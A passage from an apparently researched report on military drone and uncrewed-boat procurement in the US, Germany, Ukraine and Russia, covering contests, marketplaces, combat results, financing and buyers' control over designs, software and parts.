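| Place and date | Fort Benning, Georgia, February to March 2026 | Fort Carson, Colorado, late summer 2026 |
| Top three | Skycutter, Neros, Napatree | Long-range strike: Perennial Autonomy, Hyperscale, Neros. Close combat: Neros, ORQA US, XTEND Reality |
| Range achieved | 24% of drones reached 10 km | All 11 models tested at long range reached 15 km |
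| Planned purchases | About 30,000 drones | About 60,000 drones |

The drones' range seems to have improved greatly in about six months, but selection explains some of the difference. Before Gauntlet 2, the Pentagon held a qualifying round in Michigan for 49 companies and 79 models, which presumably eliminated the weaker models. Only 19 companies and 23 models went on to the contest itself, where operators flew 1,858 sorties, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026).

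After Gauntlet 2, the Pentagon ordered 14,000 drones from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial Autonomy (Terrill, 2026, *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition*). These orders made up more than a third of the planned purchases. An extra contest for "bomber" drones, Gauntlet 2.5, was due to begin in October. Gauntlet 3 should follow in spring 2027 and the programme end that autumn.

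The Pentagon may not get as many drones as it first announced. Oliverio reports that in December 2025 the Army said $1 billion would buy about 340,000 drones, or roughly $2,900 each. The planners expected prices to start higher and fall with each contest. Terrill reports that Neros has won about $100 million in orders. If that covers only the latest 14,000 drones, they cost about $7,100 each. If it also covers the 4,400 that Neros won through the first contest, the average is about $5,400. At those prices, $1.1 billion would buy between 150,000 and 200,000 drones. Neros may charge more than its rivals, and its orders may include other equipment. But Harper now gives the target as more than 200,000, and prices would have to fall a lot in the last two contests for the Pentagon to reach 340,000.

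### Late deliveries and Chinese parts

The winners of Gauntlet 1 had about two and a half months to deliver half their drones and four and a half months to deliver the rest. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, checked the programme's public tracker on 25 August, more than five months after the contest. The companies had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones ordered, or 60 percent, and only three of the 11 had finished. The tracker's total is lower than the 30,000 Harper reports, possibly because it leaves out some later orders. The tracker also listed the drones from Skycutter and two other companies as "pending inspection", so the military had not yet formally accepted them.

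Neros was the fastest, delivering its 2,400 drones by early July, and received an order for 2,000 more as a reward. It had specialised in mass production early, which suggests that being able to make drones in quantity is at least as scarce as being able to design a good one.

Roblin mainly blames a shortage of parts. American law bars the military from using many Chinese drone components, and Chinese factories make most of the world's cheap motors, batteries, cameras and speed controllers. Russia and Ukraine can build millions of drones a year partly because they buy these parts from China. American and European suppliers don't yet make enough of them. Sixty thousand drones with four motors each need 240,000 motors, and all the winners are looking for them at the same time.

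Pentagon officials knew about the shortage and expected the contest to make it worse for a while. They wanted to create enough demand for companies to open new component factories. Late deliveries are therefore partly a result of the plan, which also means the delivery schedule was never very realistic.

### LUCAS

The Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System, or LUCAS, is a much larger one-way attack drone that American engineers copied from the Iranian Shahed-136. Its manufacturer, SpektreWorks of Arizona, already sold a target drone, the FLM 136, that imitated the Shahed so that air-defence crews could practise shooting it down. The company developed LUCAS from the FLM 136, so it did not have to design an airframe from scratch.

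The Pentagon first showed LUCAS publicly in July 2025. On 3 December, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced that it had deployed a LUCAS squadron there. American forces first used LUCAS in combat on 28 February 2026, during strikes on Iran. *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone in Iran* (Simkins, 2026) puts its price at about $35,000. The FLM 136 weighs about 80 kilograms at take-off, can fly some 800 kilometres and can carry 18 kilograms.

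LUCAS went from public debut to combat in seven months, which is extremely short for an American weapon, but that excludes the work on the target drone and Iran's own years of development. Copying also works best when the original is simple and already proven in war. The first combat use does not show how well LUCAS performs, because Central Command listed command posts, air defences, launch sites and airfields as targets of the whole operation without saying which the drones hit.

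The Pentagon is preparing to make and use LUCAS more widely. The Army is planning units that would launch long-range attack drones at targets such as enemy warships, according to *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026). *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* (Altman, 2026) reported in November that a second company, Machina, has a $9 million contract to prove that it can build the drone with robots at remote sites. If this works, American forces could make some drones near the fighting and depend less on shipping them across an ocean. They would still have to ship the engines and electronics unless they could make those locally too.

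Also in November, the Pentagon said it had delivered more than 25,000 systems to Central Command during the year (Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026)). This total combines uncrewed systems with counter-drone equipment, so it isn't a count of LUCAS drones.

### Frequent small orders or long contracts?

Frequent contests are the better protection against obsolescence, because every six months the Pentagon can drop a design that has fallen behind and owe the manufacturer nothing more. Skycutter, for instance, won the first Gauntlet but came fourth in long-range strike in the second. Slow deliveries reduce this advantage. In late August the Pentagon was still waiting for almost 9,000 drones from the first contest, at about the time soldiers were testing newer models in Colorado.

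Germany tries to get the same protection within a long contract. "Innovation clauses" in its agreements oblige the companies to supply up-to-date technology. These clauses could work well for software, but a new warhead, battery or guidance system is harder because the Bundeswehr might have to repeat part of the qualification before trusting the changed weapon. Retesting after every change would slow upgrades, but without it troops may receive a weapon that differs from the one that passed.

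In principle, long contracts are better for factories because, as the Senate's appropriators argued, companies invest when they expect steady orders. A company in the Drone Dominance contests might sell 2,400 drones in one round, as Neros did, and then 14,000 or none in the next. But a framework contract gives a company more security only if it believes the orders will come. Germany has reduced its contract ceilings and made series production conditional on qualification, so Helsing and Stark have less certainty than the length of their contracts suggests.

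Companies that make motors and batteries can sell to whichever drone maker wins, so they care more about total demand than about any one contest. Drone Dominance creates a lot of demand, but it is due to end in autumn 2027, and a new motor factory may need longer than that to repay its cost. A multiyear order for parts, alongside frequent contests for complete drones, might solve more of the problem than a longer contract with any single drone maker.

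The two approaches also produce different evidence. The Gauntlets put rival drones through the same missions with soldiers at the controls, and the Pentagon publishes the rankings, whereas the public learned about the German failures of 2025 mostly from leaks. But a contest lasting a few weeks can't show whether a battery will still be safe after two years in a depot or a warhead will work reliably after a winter in Lithuania. For munitions that an army plans to store until a war begins, Germany's slower qualification is probably worth the wait.

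## How do states at war develop and buy them?

Ukraine and Russia use drones about as fast as they can make them, so neither has much reason to spend a year proving that a munition will last in storage. Ukraine buys from hundreds of competing makers and lets fighting units choose many of their own weapons. Russia also has small workshops, but it makes its best-known loitering munition and one-way attack drone in large factories.

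### How Ukraine buys

Ukraine's naval drones began as direct commissions. In May 2022 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU), the domestic security agency, told four engineers to "do something about the enemy fleet," according to Militarnyi's *Western Researcher Reveals Timeline of Development of Ukrainian Magura Surface Drones*. They first modified a fishing boat, then tried a hull adapted from a jet ski. On 29 October, less than six months after they began, boats of the third version attacked Sevastopol, the main base of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. The US Navy's marketplace took about as long to go from opening to an order, even though its companies had already designed their ships.

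The SBU now runs its own boats, called Sea Baby. The GUR, Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, uses the Magura family, and the navy has boats too. A security service can work quickly because the people who steer the boats, pay for them and talk to the builders all answer to the same chief. It also keeps its contracts secret, so few prices are public. An early Sea Baby cost about 8.5 million hryvnias (roughly $230,000), and private donors paid for some through a government fundraising site.

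Makers of most other drones meet the armed forces, investors and universities through Brave1, an innovation cluster that the government set up in 2023. It gives grants of 500,000 to 8 million hryvnias (about $11,000 to $180,000), depending on how mature the technology is. Its chief executive, Andrii Hrytseniuk, admits in РБК-Україна's *За рік на Brave1 Market було продано дронів на понад 35 млрд* (2026) that these sums are hardly noticeable beside what the state spends on finished weapons. The grants are meant for ideas that the market neglects. In 2025, for instance, Brave1 backed equipment that lets pilots sit in a distant bunker instead of beside their antennas, which Hrytseniuk says is now standard for interceptor drones. Brave1 also drafts legal changes, and says it has helped to amend more than 50 government resolutions and six laws.

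Brave1 also runs an online market where units can pay with points. Units upload video of their strikes, and officials check it and award points according to the target. In late 2025, killing a soldier earned 12 points. Units spend the points on drones or jammers from the catalogue, and the state pays the maker. They have spent about 5 billion hryvnias a month this way since spring 2026. Delo.ua's *За рік роботи маркетплейсу Brave1 Market військові замовили зброї на один мільярд* puts the first year's orders at $1 billion and the number of items received at 500,000. In the first nine months of 2026, units ordered more than 590,000 aerial drones on the market, according to Укрінформ's *Військові цьогоріч замовили понад 590 тисяч дронів на Brave1 Market* (2026). The United States hopes to buy about a third as many in two years through its Drone Dominance Program.

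With a points system, drones go to the crews who use them best, and makers learn quickly which products work. But crews earn points for what a camera can record. A unit that holds a quiet sector, or prevents an attack by watching a road, may earn few points and still need drones.

A second market, DOT-Chain Defence, gives units a budget instead. The Defence Procurement Agency, the defence ministry's buying office, opened it in July 2025 and handles the contracts and payments. By November 2026 the market had delivered more than 1.5 million drones and other items, worth over 100 billion hryvnias (more than $2 billion), according to h.ua's *DOT-Chain Defence* (2026). The catalogue lists over 1,800 products from 300 Ukrainian makers. Goods in stock arrive in eight days on average and pre-orders in six weeks. More than 500 units are customers, according to Mukhina's *Fifteen months ago, Ukraine's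 online arms store for front-line units didn't exist* (2026).

The market is growing fast. By August its total had reached 69.2 billion hryvnias for 1.2 million items, according to Центр журналистских расследований's *Более миллиона дронов получили военные за год из-за DOT-Chain Defence* (2026). Deliveries since then have run at about 10 billion hryvnias a month, nearly double the first year's average. The items also seem to be getting more expensive, possibly because units are ordering more ground robots. But the market supplies only one in five of the drones that the agency buys, and central contracts still provide the rest. The two markets' totals may overlap, so adding them could count some drones twice.

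In August 2026 Brave1 began letting units order drones to their own specification. A unit can set more than 17 characteristics, including the camera, payload and type of radio link. InternetUA's *Brave1 Market дозволив військовим замовляти дрони "під себе"* (2026) reports that makers bid anonymously, and that the lowest price wins if two offers are technically identical. For now units must pay with their own money, and can order only FPV attack drones and aeroplane-shaped interceptors.

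Ukraine's factories can make more weapons than its government can afford. Officials put their capacity at about $35 billion a year in 2025. In 2024, Denmark began filling part of the gap by paying Ukrainian factories directly for weapons instead of sending its own. Under this "Danish model", Ukraine's defence ministry proposes weapons and makers, and Danish officials examine each company, its prices and the risk of corruption before releasing the money. The first purchase, 18 howitzers, reached the army in about two months. Other governments joined, and the European Union added income from frozen Russian assets. Funders provided more than €500 million through the model in 2024 and planned over €1.3 billion for 2025. The model suits drones particularly well because their makers are close enough to the front to repair and change them.

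### From explosive boats to drone carriers

Ukrainians built their first uncrewed boats from jet-ski and motorboat parts and shop-bought electronics, according to the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. Operators on shore steered them by video over a satellite link. Crews soon complained that the warheads were too small, the range too short and the hulls too easy to spot. The Ukrainian Week reports that the builders dealt with these faults in the next models.

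| Boat | Revealed or first used | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Magura V3 | Autumn 2022 | First version ready for production; carries up to 200 kg |
| Magura V5 | 2023 | 5.5 metres; carries up to 320 kg about 830 km |
| Sea Baby | 2023 | 6 metres; carries up to 850 kg; range 1,000 km |
| Improved Sea Baby | March 2024 | Stronger hull for rough water |
| Magura V7 | 2025 | About 7.5 metres; can carry two Sidewinder anti-aircraft missiles |
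| Upgraded Sea Baby | October 2025 | SBU gives a range of 1,500 km and a payload of 2,000 kg |
| Magura MV11 | August 2026 | Larger boat that carries interceptor drones and can stay out for days |

Most of the earlier figures come from *Overview Of Maritime Drones (USVs) Of The Russo-Ukrainian War, 2022-24*, a catalogue on the naval analyst H. I. Sutton's website. They are largely claims by manufacturers and officials, so the real ranges may be shorter in bad weather or with a full load.

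The boats grew because Russia changed its defences. Russian helicopters and aircraft hunted the early boats, so Ukraine put anti-aircraft missiles on some of the later ones. When Russia kept its ships behind barriers in port, the boats began to carry weapons that could fly over the barriers. A Sea Baby can now hold six to eight FPV drones, according to Russian accounts cited in *Ukraine is launching strike-drones from everything* (Livingstone, 2026). Some of these drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which Russia can't jam. The Magura MV11 goes further and can work as a floating battery against enemy drones, according to *Ukraine's Newest USV Is A Super Sized Mothership Packed With Anti-Drone Interceptors* (Trevithick, 2026).

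These changes have also made the boats less expendable, since one loaded with missiles or interceptors is worth recovering. Ukraine is therefore moving towards reusable vessels like those the US Navy started with, though Ukraine's are still far smaller.

Ukraine has also developed underwater drones, which are less vulnerable to guns and aircraft. The small Toloka works like a torpedo that can wait for a target, but its communications mast has to stay above the surface. The larger Marichka is six metres long and has a reported range of 1,000 kilometres. It costs about $433,000, a tiny fraction of the price of an Orca, which is much bigger and can travel roughly 12 times as far. In December 2025 the SBU said it had used another underwater drone, Sub Sea Baby, against a Russian submarine in port.

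### What the boats did to the Black Sea Fleet

Missiles, not boats, caused several of the fleet's most famous losses. UNITED24 Media's *All the Black Sea Fleet vessels Russia has lost*, from the Ukrainian government's own outlet, credits missiles with sinking the flagship Moskva and the landing ship Saratov in 2022. The main results for the boats are these:

| Target | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
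| Olenegorsky Gornyak, landing ship | August 2023 | Confirmed: badly damaged, towed to port |
| Ivanovets, missile corvette | February 2024 | Confirmed: sunk |
| Tsezar Kunikov, landing ship | February 2024 | Confirmed: sunk, also according to Russian sources |
| Sergey Kotov, patrol ship | March 2024 | Confirmed: sunk |
| One or two Su-30 fighters | May 2025 | Ukrainian claim |
| Submarine at Novorossiysk | December 2025 | Ukrainian claim of serious damage; Russia denies it |

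The GUR said Magura boats shot down the fighters with missiles near Novorossiysk. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Ukrainian maritime drone shoots down Russian fighter jet in historic strike* (2025) notes that this would be the first time a naval drone had destroyed a combat aircraft. Sutton's catalogue tentatively credits an SBU boat with a kill at about the same time, so even the Ukrainian account is unclear.

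People close to the programme told Sutton that the Magura V5 alone had destroyed at least 17 naval targets, which is hard to reconcile with independent counts of major ships. Warsearcher's *Russian Black Sea Fleet* lists 11 or 12 vessels destroyed by all weapons up to March 2024, with a combined displacement of about 34,000 tons. The 17 presumably include small patrol boats and targets destroyed in later attacks. The three confirmed sinkings in the table come to roughly 6,000 tonnes, less than a fifth of Warsearcher's total, while the Moskva accounts for about a third of that total.

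The boats had a greater effect on where Russian ships could go. In RUSI's *Uncrewed Platforms Have Been Critical to Ukraine’s Success in the Black Sea*, Sutton argues that missiles fired from the Ukrainian shore could drive Russia from the north-western Black Sea but couldn't threaten it further south and east. The boats could threaten it there, even though Ukraine lost about ten for each success. Failed attacks also helped, because Russian commanders had to guard every voyage. Most of the fleet moved to Novorossiysk, on the eastern shore, and Ukraine reopened its sea trade.

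*The Novorossiysk Trap*, a study of satellite images by the Ukrainian research group PLITKA, gives missiles more of the credit. It says the fleet left Sevastopol in autumn 2023 because British- and French-made cruise missiles could reach it there. The two accounts are largely compatible, since missiles made the Crimean ports dangerous and boats did the same for the open sea. But another navy would be wrong to expect the same result from boats alone.

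Novorossiysk has not been safe either. PLITKA counts four strikes on the base between March and August 2026, and an image from 19 August shows burn marks on both of the fleet's modern frigates. Aerial drones did much of this, though the August attack combined jet-powered drones, cruise missiles and boats. After another strike on 9 September, 24 Канал's *Появились спутниковые снимки поврежденных в Новороссийске кораблей* (2026) reported hits on four warships, and Ракурс's *Спутник зафиксировал повреждение трех российских военных кораблей в порту Новороссийска* reported that satellite images confirmed damage to three.

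The Black Sea Fleet has lost most of its freedom to sail but can still fire from near its ports. *Weekly Brief* (Owl Insight, 2026) records launches of Kalibr cruise missiles from the fleet's area on the night of 19 November, during an attack on Ukraine.

With few warships at sea, Ukraine has used its boats to attack tankers. The SBU claimed attacks on two tankers, the Kairos and the Virat, off the Turkish coast in November 2025. Regionews' *Спецоперація СБУ* (2026) reports that a Sea Baby disabled another tanker near Yalta in July 2026.

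Russia is copying Ukraine's drone boats. In August 2025 a Russian naval drone struck the Ukrainian reconnaissance ship Simferopol near the mouth of the Danube, and Oryx (2022), a regularly updated list of losses, records the ship as destroyed. Russian forces are now receiving surface drones called Orkan and Vizir, according to StrategyPage's *Russia* (2026). In September 2026 Ukraine said one of its drone boats had destroyed a Russian one with a machine gun. *First-Ever Kill Of A Drone Boat By Another Drone Boat* (Altman and Ellis-Jones, 2026) describes this as the first time one drone boat has destroyed another.

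### Russia's Lancet and Shahed

Russia's main loitering munition, the Lancet, comes from ZALA Aero, a company in the Kalashnikov group that already made reconnaissance drones. ZALA presented it in 2019, and Russia tried it in Syria before using it widely in Ukraine. A common version weighs about 12 kilograms, flies for around 40 minutes and costs roughly $35,000. A separate drone usually finds the target, often a howitzer, and an operator then steers the Lancet by video. In 2023 Russian state television showed ZALA producing Lancets in a converted shopping centre in Izhevsk. Later versions fly further, and some have software that can complete an attack after jamming cuts the link to the operator.

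Russia bought a foreign design for its longer-range drones. It began firing Iranian Shahed-136 drones at Ukraine in autumn 2022, and agreed soon afterwards to make them at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan more than 1,000 kilometres from the front. Leaked documents describe a deal worth about $1.75 billion for 6,000 drones, along with equipment and know-how. Workers would first assemble Iranian kits, then make the airframes themselves, and finally build nearly the whole drone in Russia.

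Russia publishes no production figures, so the estimates below come mainly from Ukrainian officials and leaked documents.

| Period | Estimated output | Estimated price per drone |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Imports from Iran | About $200,000 |
| 2023 | About 2,700 at Alabuga | $193,000 in the Iranian contract |
| January–September 2024 | About 5,800 at Alabuga | No reliable figure |
| Mid-2025 | Between 2,700 and 5,500 a month | About $70,000 |
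| January 2026 | About 400 a day, counting several types | No reliable figure |

Estimates for 2025 may vary widely because some counts seem to include the cheap decoys that Russia sends along with its armed drones. CSIS's figure of about 5,300 launches in October 2025 fits the higher estimate better. On either estimate, output rose at least tenfold in two years, while the price fell by about two thirds.

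Alabuga needed many workers, so it employed teenagers from its own technical college and recruited young women from Africa, some of whom said they had expected other jobs. It also needed Chinese engines and electronics. Because the design was simple and already complete, managers could concentrate on the factory, and engineers could add cameras, larger warheads and better protection against jamming during production.

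Russia's method is better suited to a weapon that hits buildings and power stations, because these targets don't move. Ukraine's suits weapons for the front line, where the enemy's jamming keeps changing. A large factory is also an obvious target. Ukraine has attacked Alabuga several times, though production continued to grow.

### What can peacetime buyers copy?

The most useful practice to copy is probably close contact between users and makers. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, says that feedback from the front let builders improve the Magura V5 and Sea Baby in months rather than years. A peacetime army can also create this contact if it gives units a small budget, lets them choose from a catalogue and publishes their reviews. It can also pay for many cheap prototypes, as Brave1 does, and expect most of them to fail.

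Canada is trying part of this with an online drone marketplace. Shephard's *Canada’s new military drone marketplace targets rapid acquisition pipeline* reports that the first contracts should bring thousands of uncrewed systems, but that the government has yet to set the quantities, the mix or the deadline for a promised tenfold expansion. This is a serious gap because the number of makers a marketplace can support depends on how much the state buys. Ukraine can support 300 makers in one catalogue because its units order tens of thousands of drones a month. A peacetime army that buys a few thousand a year could keep only a handful in business, even with a good marketplace.

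Foreign forces can also buy a finished weapon instead of copying the system that produced it. Livingstone reports that American special forces sank a target ship with a Magura during the 2026 Balikatan exercise off the Philippines. Buyers get a design that years of combat have improved, but they still have to learn to use and maintain the weapon.

Ukraine accepts the drawbacks of speed because waiting would be worse. Quality varies, and some faults appear only in action. In 2023, uncrewed boats attacked the Russian intelligence ships Ivan Khurs and Priazovye. Both attacks failed, and Sutton's catalogue suggests that some of the boats had stopped working before Russian gunners fired at them. Longer trials might have found the problem, but they would also have delayed the boats that worked, and such a delay does much less harm to a country at peace.

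Corruption is a risk when many buyers make small purchases quickly. In August 2025 Ukraine's anti-corruption bureau accused a member of parliament, local officials and National Guard officers of inflating drone and jammer contracts and taking kickbacks of up to 30 percent. The anonymous bids on Brave1 Market are a sensible response, since a buyer can't easily favour a friend's company without knowing which offer it made. The system also records each decision and requires units to explain why they refused an offer. These safeguards work less well for secret commissions by security services, where outsiders can't see the bids or prices.

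Rapid revision also makes legal checks harder. Even at war, states have to decide whether a new weapon can be used lawfully. A different camera probably wouldn't affect that decision, but new software that changes how a drone picks its target might. Brave1's custom orders can include models that have not been through the defence ministry's usual registration. If hundreds of units order their own variants, lawyers probably could not examine every change that matters.

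CSIS's *Maritime Domain Lessons from Russia-Ukraine* raises the question of how far the Black Sea resembles other waters. A Magura V5 can cross much of it on one tank of fuel. Turkey has closed the straits to Russian and Ukrainian warships, so Russia couldn't bring in replacements for the ships it lost. Ukraine also had satellite communications that Russia failed to cut off, and Sutton doubts that the boats would have been nearly as effective a few years earlier, before such links existed.

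A war over Taiwan would differ in most of these respects. Guam is about 2,700 kilometres from the island, nearly twice the range claimed for the newest Sea Baby, and China could attack the satellites or replace its lost ships. Boats already hidden along Taiwan's coast would have a much shorter trip. The Baltic is small and has only a few Russian bases, so conditions there are even closer to those in which Ukraine's boats succeeded.

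## What do governments and companies each bring, and who controls the result?

The engineers who built Ukraine's first naval drones worked directly for the security service that used them. A government at peace more often buys from a company that has already spent its investors' money on a design. This is cheaper for the government at first, but the company may then own the design and be the only one able to change the software.

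### Who loses money if the weapon fails?

Governments contribute money, test ranges and the prospect of orders. Companies contribute engineers, factories and, increasingly, money. How they split the cost largely determines who bears the loss if the weapon doesn't work.

| Arrangement | Example | Who loses most if the weapon fails |
|---|---|---|
| Government-funded development | The Pentagon's four Overlord ships | Taxpayers |
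| Shared funding | The Ghost Shark prototypes | The government and the company, according to their shares |
| Private development before an order | HII's Romulus | The company and its investors |
| Contractor-owned, contractor-operated service | Saildrone's patrol craft for Denmark | The company, which loses its vessel |
| Licensed production abroad | Iran's Shahed-136, made in Russia | The country that pays for the factory |

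Even when a government funds development, the type of contract determines who pays for overruns. Taxpayers pay if the contract reimburses the company's costs, but the company pays if the price is fixed. Boeing has lost more than $7 billion on a fixed-price contract for a US Air Force tanker aircraft. After losses like that, a company may refuse fixed prices for anything it hasn't built before.

HII started work on its Romulus vessel well before the US Navy ordered ten of them in September 2026. It began lining up partners, suppliers and production capacity in 2025, according to its press release, carried by Seapower Magazine as *HII Wins U.S. Navy Contract for 10 ROMULUS USVs* (2026). The release doesn't include the amount HII spent. If the Navy had chosen other builders, HII would have had to find another customer or write the money off. Blue Water Autonomy faced that problem when the Navy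 cancelled the earlier programme.

The Navy still carries some of the risk, because it will lose time if the finished ships perform poorly, even if HII has to fix them at its own expense. HII's longest test covered 420 nautical miles in 28 hours, an average of 15 knots, whereas the Navy's 2025 requirement was 25 knots. A photograph published with the release shows a Romulus under construction, so HII may have tested its software on a different boat.

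Under a service contract, the customer pays for results such as days of surveillance and never owns the vessel. In 2025 Denmark hired four Saildrone Voyagers, each about ten metres long, to watch its waters. Service contracts are a good way to try a new technology because the customer can let the contract end. They are less suitable for armed vessels because a company's civilian employees could end up taking part in combat. The US Navy, which is considering such contracts for its medium vessels, would probably need its own people to control any missiles.

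Licensed production gives a country a proven weapon without years of design work, though the country still has to build the factory, as Russia did at Alabuga. Companies also make such deals. In 2021 Rheinmetall agreed to produce and sell the Israeli company UVision's Hero loitering munitions in Europe through an Italian subsidiary. Rheinmetall could then offer a loitering munition years before it had its own FV-014, but it depended on UVision for the design.

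### Who builds them, and with whose money?

The established companies have far larger sales than the newcomers, and uncrewed weapons are a small part of their business. Most of the figures below come from the companies' own statements.

| Builder | Sales or money raised | Relevant orders |
|---|---|---|
| HII | Sales of $11.5 billion in 2024 | Ten Romulus vessels, about $400 million at the Navy's average price |
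| Rheinmetall | Sales of about €9.8 billion in 2024 | First FV-014 order, €300 million |
| Anduril | Sales of $2.2 billion in 2025; raised $5 billion in May 2026 | Ghost Shark, A$1.7 billion |
| Saronic | Raised $600 million in February 2025 and more in 2026 | Ten Marauders, about $400 million at the average price; Corsair, more than $400 million |
| Helsing | Raised $1.8 billion in July 2026 | First HX-2 instalment, €269 million |
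| Stark | Raised $62 million in August 2025 | First Virtus instalment, €269 million |

HII had a backlog of about $49 billion at the end of 2024, mostly for crewed warships and submarines. Ten Romulus vessels add less than 1 percent to that, and HII has also sold more than 750 of its small Remus underwater vehicles. It could survive the failure of the whole Romulus programme. Rheinmetall, with a backlog of €55 billion at the end of 2024, is in a similar position. Saronic and Stark do not have other orders on that scale, so they have stronger reasons to hurry and more to lose from a bad test.

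Investors have been willing to take that risk. Defence start-ups raised $14.6 billion in the first five months of 2026, compared with a record $9.6 billion in all of 2025, according to Tech Times' *Defense Tech Funding Smashes Records* (2026). Anduril's round was about a third of the 2026 total. CFi.CN's *Anduril拟以千亿估值融资 国防科技受追捧* (2026), a summary of foreign press reports, puts venture investment at just over $12 billion for the first half of the year, so the two counts evidently cover different deals. It also reports that investors valued Helsing at $18 billion in July.

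Anduril's value has risen much faster than its sales. The May round valued it at $61 billion, twice as much as a year earlier (Washington Technology, *Anduril hauls in $5B for Series H round*, 2026). In July the company was discussing another round at about $100 billion, a valuation that would rival Lockheed Martin's (Jeans and Wang, *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation*, 2026). Lockheed's sales are more than 30 times as large as Anduril's. In October employees sold $1.3 billion of their shares at a price that valued Anduril at $90 billion (Dina, *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May*, 2026). Because the employees were the sellers, the deal gave the company no new money for factories.

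Investors value Anduril at $90 billion, about 41 times its 2025 sales, which only makes sense if they expect governments to buy much more from it. For now, governments benefit because investors pay for factories that taxpayers might otherwise have to fund. If the orders don't come, some of these companies will probably fail or merge, and a navy could be left with boats that nobody supports.

Companies have already spent some of the money on factories and shipyards. In March 2026 Anduril opened Arsenal-1, a $900 million plant with more than 5 million square feet of production space, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Saronic bought a Louisiana shipyard in 2025 to build Marauder. Helsing said in early 2025 that its first factory, in southern Germany, could make more than 1,000 HX-2s a month. If so, the factory could complete the 4,300 munitions reported for Helsing's first German instalment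 in under five months, and would then need new orders to stay busy.

The state owns China's main builders of uncrewed vessels and loitering munitions. The China State Shipbuilding Corporation makes warships and has shown a 58-metre armed uncrewed vessel, while groups such as Norinco and the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation make missiles and loitering munitions. Private companies also take part, including Yunzhou Tech, which builds uncrewed boats. The state groups don't publish what they earn from uncrewed weapons, so outsiders can't properly compare them with Anduril or HII.

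When a state company's weapon fails, the state bears the loss as both owner and customer. The state can also keep a factory open without orders, which a venture-funded company can't do for long. But state ownership doesn't guarantee steady production. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which tracks the arms trade, reported that the arms revenues of China's largest producers fell 10 percent in 2024 as corruption investigations delayed contracts.

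### The argument over Peter Thiel

Both German start-ups have billionaire backers. Spotify's founder, Daniel Ek, backs Helsing, and the American investor Peter Thiel backs Stark (Page, 2026, *Germany awards Stark and Helsing contracts to deliver next-generation strike drones*). Some musicians removed their work from Spotify in 2025 because of Ek's investment. Thiel has been more controversial in Germany because he co-founded the data company Palantir, has supported Donald Trump and has questioned whether freedom and democracy are compatible.

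Critics worry that Germany would depend on a company whose investor has political ties to another government. Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, is also a major investor in Anduril, which competes with Stark for some customers. The usual answer is that a minority investor doesn't run a company or decide where its weapons go. Germany also controls Stark's exports, whoever owns the shares.

Thiel's influence depends on the rights attached to his stake as well as its size, because even a small shareholder can have a board seat, a veto over certain decisions or access to confidential information. German law lets the government examine a foreign investor's purchase of 10 percent or more of the votes in an arms maker, and smaller stakes can matter if they carry special rights. An arms buyer worried about an investor can write limits on access and changes of ownership into the contract. This is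 probably more useful than excluding all American money, which would make it hard for European start-ups to raise enough.

### What the buyer controls after delivery

In ordinary American contracts, rights to a design's technical data depend largely on who paid to develop it. If the government paid, it can usually give the drawings to another manufacturer. If both sides paid, it can normally do so for government work. If the company paid, the government's rights are much narrower. Private development therefore saves the Navy money at first but may leave it unable to order the same ship from a second yard. Other transaction agreements, which the Navy used for its medium vessels, let the two sides negotiate these rights, so a buyer can ask for more before committing itself.

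The European Union's SAFE loans require that the contractor for larger drones and other complex systems be able to change the design without restrictions from a country outside the programme. A European factory that assembles a foreign drone might not qualify, even if most of the parts are European.

Repair raises a similar problem. An army that lacks the manuals or software keys has to send equipment back to the manufacturer or wait for the company's technicians. Members of Congress tried to use the defence act for fiscal 2026 to give the American military a broader right to repair its own equipment, but negotiators removed the provision.

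A buyer wants the manufacturer to update the software often, but not to change it without permission. The innovation clauses in Germany's contracts cover frequent updates. Governments worry more about unauthorized changes, because a company that can update a weapon remotely might also be able to disable it.

In September 2022, Ukrainian drone boats lost their Starlink satellite connection as they approached Sevastopol. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs Starlink, later said that the service had never been active near Crimea and that he had refused a request to turn it on for the attack. Ukraine couldn't use its own boats as planned without a service that a private company controlled.

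Video and sensor recordings from real attacks are valuable because engineers can use them to train the next version of the software. A manufacturer that keeps the recordings can improve its product for every customer, including the first buyer's rivals. If the armed forces keep them instead, they can offer the recordings to several companies and avoid depending on one. Ukraine has taken this approach. It collects battlefield video centrally and gives selected companies and allies access to train their models.

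HII advertises Odyssey, the software that controls Romulus, as having an "open architecture" that can accept new sensors and outside AI algorithms. Another company's program for recognising ships, for example, could run alongside Odyssey. But the Navy might still be unable to replace Odyssey with a competitor's system. To do that, it would need full documentation of how the software controls the engines and steering, and the right to share that documentation. The small-boat accidents of 2025 also showed that combining software from different suppliers takes a lot of testing, even when everyone involved has agreed to do it.

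A government that owns the design and software may still be unable to build more weapons if it can't get the parts. Electric motors need magnets made with rare-earth metals, and China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for several of these metals and the magnets that contain them. Battery supplies are also vulnerable. After China sanctioned the American drone maker Skydio in October 2024, the company lost its main battery supplier and limited customers to one battery per drone.

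Chips are somewhat different because the leading designs are American, although factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones. Export controls have not kept American-designed chips out of Russian weapons. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that Russia's V2U carried a computing module from the American company Nvidia on a Chinese-made board. Some companies now try to make scarce parts themselves. Anduril has bought and expanded a maker of solid rocket motors, though ordinary battery-powered drones don't need these motors.

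### May an AI company limit military use?

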